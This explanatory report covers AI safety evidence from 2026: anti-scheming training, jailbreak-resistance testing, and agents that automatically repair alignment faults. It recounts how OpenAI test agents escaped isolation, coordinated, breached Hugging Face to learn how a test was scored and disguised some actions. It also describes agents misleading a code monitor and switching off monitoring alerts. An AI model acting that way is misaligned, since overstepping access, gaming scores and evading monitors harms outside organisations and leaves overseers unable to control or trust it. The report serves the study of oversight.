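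The researchers then ran 26 tests that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In a separate experiment, the training largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had given it, though further red teaming still brought out misbehaviour.

The researchers could not rule out that the thirtyfold reduction in covert actions came partly from the models' awareness of being tested. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered this reasoning, they found that covert actions became rarer if the models were aware of a test and more common if they were not.

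The possible effect of recognising tests can be estimated roughly by assuming that o3 acts covertly only in runs it takes to be real, and that it took all of them to be real before the training. If the trained model recognised 90% of the runs as tests, its overall rate of 0.4% implies a rate of 4% in the remaining tenth, which is still less than a third of the original 13%. The model would have had to recognise about 97% of the runs as tests for the training to have achieved nothing. Even Astra, a much later model, mentioned being tested in at most about half of Apollo's runs. So the training probably did reduce covert behaviour, though perhaps by much less than thirtyfold.

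### Safeguards that take longer to defeat

The UK's AI Security Institute has repeatedly tried to get around companies' safeguards, and its results are good evidence that the safeguards have improved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released about six months apart. The institute's experts needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for dangerous biological requests in the earlier model, and hours in the later one. However, protection tended to be stronger in biology than in other areas.

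If a jailbreak takes several hours of expert work, that will put off an impatient amateur but not a well-funded group. The extra time also protects less if an expert publishes the method, because others can then copy it in minutes until the company blocks it. The improvement therefore helps most when the company also looks for new jailbreaks and fixes its filters quickly.

### Automated repair of known failures

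Fixing a model's faults takes researchers' time, and models could do some of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether models can fix ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so the company has an interest in the result.

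For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model, with two to seven billion weights, for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared what they learned on a forum.

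The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 40% to 70% had closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks for each fault with a geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any one benchmark doesn't improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by excelling at one and ignoring the rest.

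For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and to nearly all of the longer conversations held by Petri, the automated auditor. However, faults described as "mitigated" were not necessarily eliminated. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The check on general skill was also lenient. It rejected a method only if the whole 95% interval on some test lay below the original model's, so it could miss a small loss.

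Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the humans, who couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts. The agents had a clearer advantage in cost, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a human.

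The test closest to real development used an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 put together some 2,400 training examples that raised this version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released model, after its full training, scored 72%. But the agent had been optimising for this kind of audit, so the comparison is biased in favour of the version trained on its examples.

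Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code. The reported results include none of these attempts.

This work could make the fourth step faster and cheaper for faults that somebody has already identified and can measure. It doesn't help with the first step, since the agents need a benchmark to work on. In the summer of 2026 nobody had a benchmark for agents that secretly organise themselves on a company's own server.

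### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was one of the better-prepared companies when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It led on risk assessment, with a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's index. The index used evidence up to June 3, 2026, five weeks before the break-in.

They did so while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the test on isolated computers and, to measure the models' full ability, left out the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used it to post messages to each other and to reach the internet. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face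 incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who later handled the problem didn't grasp its significance |
| June 27 | Probed the research network during a test | Responders traced an alert to the test and advised that it needn't stop |
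| July 4–7 | Overloaded the package server | Took the server offline, closed the known routes and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Rebuilt the message board and got back onto the internet | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16–17 | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Learned of the breach from Hugging Face's announcement, and asked as a customer whether its data was safe |
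| July 19–20 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated a new alert, connected the agents to the breach and began stopping the tests |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Others declined, and some of them wrote that the attack was unethical.

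METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they assumed that OpenAI's scoring program would check how they had obtained the flags. The program made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

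All four steps failed at some point. In May, staff detected the behaviour, but the right people didn't learn how significant it was. In June, responders had the finding but didn't act on it. In July, they acted but closed only the routes they knew about, and the agents found others within days. Detection also failed during the attack, when OpenAI saw nothing for a week.

The three warnings gave less protection than three independent ones would have. OpenAI misunderstood each in the same way, treating the activity as a security fault to repair and overlooking what it showed about the models. If the warnings had been independent and each had carried a 40% chance of stopping the agents, as in the invented example above, the chance that at least one succeeded would have been 78%. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several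 signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced afterwards would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and software it uses for customers also cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. If these figures are right, OpenAI already had safeguards that could have prevented the attack and hadn't applied them to the test. But the figures are OpenAI's own, and it refined the monitors used in its investigation after it knew what to look for. A new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch.

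Training had made the problem worse, because the scoring sometimes rewarded agents that succeeded by probing systems they weren't supposed to touch. OpenAI found that such probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. The company said it had begun developing many of the methods it was now applying more broadly well before July.

METR's inquiry adds independent evidence about the agents, but little about OpenAI's failure to respond. Its investigators read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI agents that they considered often unreliable. They found that in about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had disguised some of what they did, always on a small scale. But METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the incidents during training, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. Outsiders therefore rely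 largely on OpenAI's own account of how the warnings got lost. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wanted companies to log all such incidents and ideally let outsiders investigate the most serious ones, including how training had produced the behaviour.

### Pauses and a lawsuit

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It then introduced the two-week training pause, stricter isolation and wider monitoring described earlier. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until August 28 and moved staff to safety and security. It also set clearer rules on who must respond to an alarm and who can stop a run. These rules address the second and third steps.

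The pauses reduced one risk while they lasted, since a model that isn't running can't attack anyone. Their lasting effect depends on whether the new controls work, and the early signs are mixed. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests went badly, so by then a bad result could stop a release. But in October the company reported that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is a serious weakness because the company's plan relies heavily on monitors.

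California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company misled people about its safety and created a public nuisance, which in California law means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the hack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth before safety, and said it was only one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these are cases in which OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing, rather than 80 confirmed attacks.

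OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. This is a fair point about the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions. No court has ruled on either claim.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases once, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently. The request for a court order matters more, because a judge could require the company to monitor its tests and isolate them properly. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct.

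### When the test does the damage

California's lawsuit against OpenAI blames the Hugging Face breach on the company's decision to test dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" (quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If the allegation is correct, a safety test caused the harm.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. ITPro linked misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI security.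 Outside testers can therefore add risk as well as reduce it, especially if several companies rely on one firm that makes the same mistake for all of them.

Good testing practice makes such accidents more likely, because testers try to draw out a model's full abilities by reducing its refusals and giving it more tools and time. The more reasoning OpenAI's agents were allowed to do, the more likely they were to join the message board. A less thorough test would be safer to run but more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

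The risk from the test must be weighed against the risk it reduces. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster after release, and that testing it and acting on the results prevents 40% of such disasters. Testing then reduces the risk by two percentage points. If running the test has a 1% chance of causing an equally bad disaster, that cancels half of the reduction. This is a reason to improve the isolation rather than abandon testing, because a company that releases the model untested accepts the full 5% risk.

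Harder tests also need more dangerous material. Axios reported that the testing company EquiStamp had been asked to build a cybersecurity test from serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said it would have to buy information about them on the exploit market, where one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the bidders. Anyone who stole the finished test could use it to break into other people's systems without the help of an AI model.

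Better isolation has limits. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Monitoring can help without undermining a test. A filter that blocks hacking would hide what the model can do, but a monitor can let the model attack its practice target and alert staff only when it goes beyond that target. OpenAI had such monitors in July but hadn't connected them to ExploitGym.

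### Why comparing companies proves little

Comparing companies by these incidents establishes little about whether safety teams work. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the largest safety teams, yet their agents broke into other organisations. xAI, on the other hand, had very few safety staff when Grok users made large numbers of sexual images of real people, including children.

The companies' models and uses are too different for a direct comparison. Grok's image tool was built into a social network, so any user could make an abusive image and post it to a large audience within minutes. OpenAI's agents were taking an extremely hard hacking test on an experimental model that the public couldn't use. The first case requires filters and age checks, while the second requires isolation and monitoring, and a company could be excellent at one set of safeguards and careless about the other.

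Some kinds of harm are also more visible to the public than others. Anyone on X could see the images, but a break-in by an internal agent may stay hidden unless the victim notices or the company investigates. If one company has ten such incidents and reports the eight it detects, while another has 30 and reports the three it detects, the second will look safer despite having three times as many. If xAI has disclosed fewer escapes than OpenAI, the reason may be that it had fewer or that fewer people were looking for them. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported that the state was pursuing an investigation of xAI, which could bring out records that the company hasn't published.

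Risk can also affect staffing, because a company with more dangerous models has more reason to hire safety staff, just as a town with more fires needs more firefighters. Comparing incidents and staff numbers across companies would then make safety teams look harmful even if they prevented many disasters.

The warnings that X's safety teams gave before the Grok scandal passed the first two of the four steps and failed at the third. Giving the teams the power to delay the feature might have made a great difference at that step, but making them bigger probably would not have.

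### What workplace inspections can teach

Researchers who study workplace safety have the same difficulty. Inspectors often visit a factory because of an accident or complaint, so inspected factories may have more injuries than others even if inspections help. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons, even with statistical adjustments, can give highly inaccurate estimates.

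California's workplace safety agency chose some sites for inspection at random, so a worse safety record couldn't explain a difference between inspected and uninspected sites. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but weren't chosen, tracking how injuries and business results changed over time in each group.

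Levine (2012) told Congress that inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no loss of jobs, wages or sales, and inspected firms were no more likely to close. The size of the effect on injuries is fairly uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 2% to 18%, but it is unlikely to be zero. The evidence that inspections did not reduce jobs is weaker, because a study this size could miss a small loss.

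This result is encouraging for people who want outside inspectors at AI companies. It concerns harm to people rather than test scores, and it contradicts the idea that inspection must badly damage a business. But as in Gujarat, a public authority could punish firms for breaking known rules, so voluntary review of AI companies may have a much smaller effect.

The hazards also differ. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, and how to fit one has long been known, but nobody has an equally reliable way to see or repair a model's tendency to sabotage its developer. Workplace injuries are common enough to count, while the disasters that worry AI researchers are rare or have never happened. An inspection regime that reduced the chance of such a disaster by 9% could be extremely valuable, but no study could detect the reduction.

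There are too few companies for a similar experiment. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine, compared with the 818 workplaces in California. But a company could randomly assign half of its internal coding tasks to agents with a new safeguard and half to agents without it, monitor both groups in the same way, and count serious misbehaviour in each. In OpenAI's simulation, monitors raised serious flags on 0.135% of Sol's tasks. At that rate, by a standard calculation, the trial would need about 35,000 tasks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a safeguard that halves the misbehaviour. OpenAI's simulation replayed more than 54,000 tasks, so a trial of this size is feasible. The people who grade the flags shouldn't know which group a task came from, and ideally they wouldn't work for the company.
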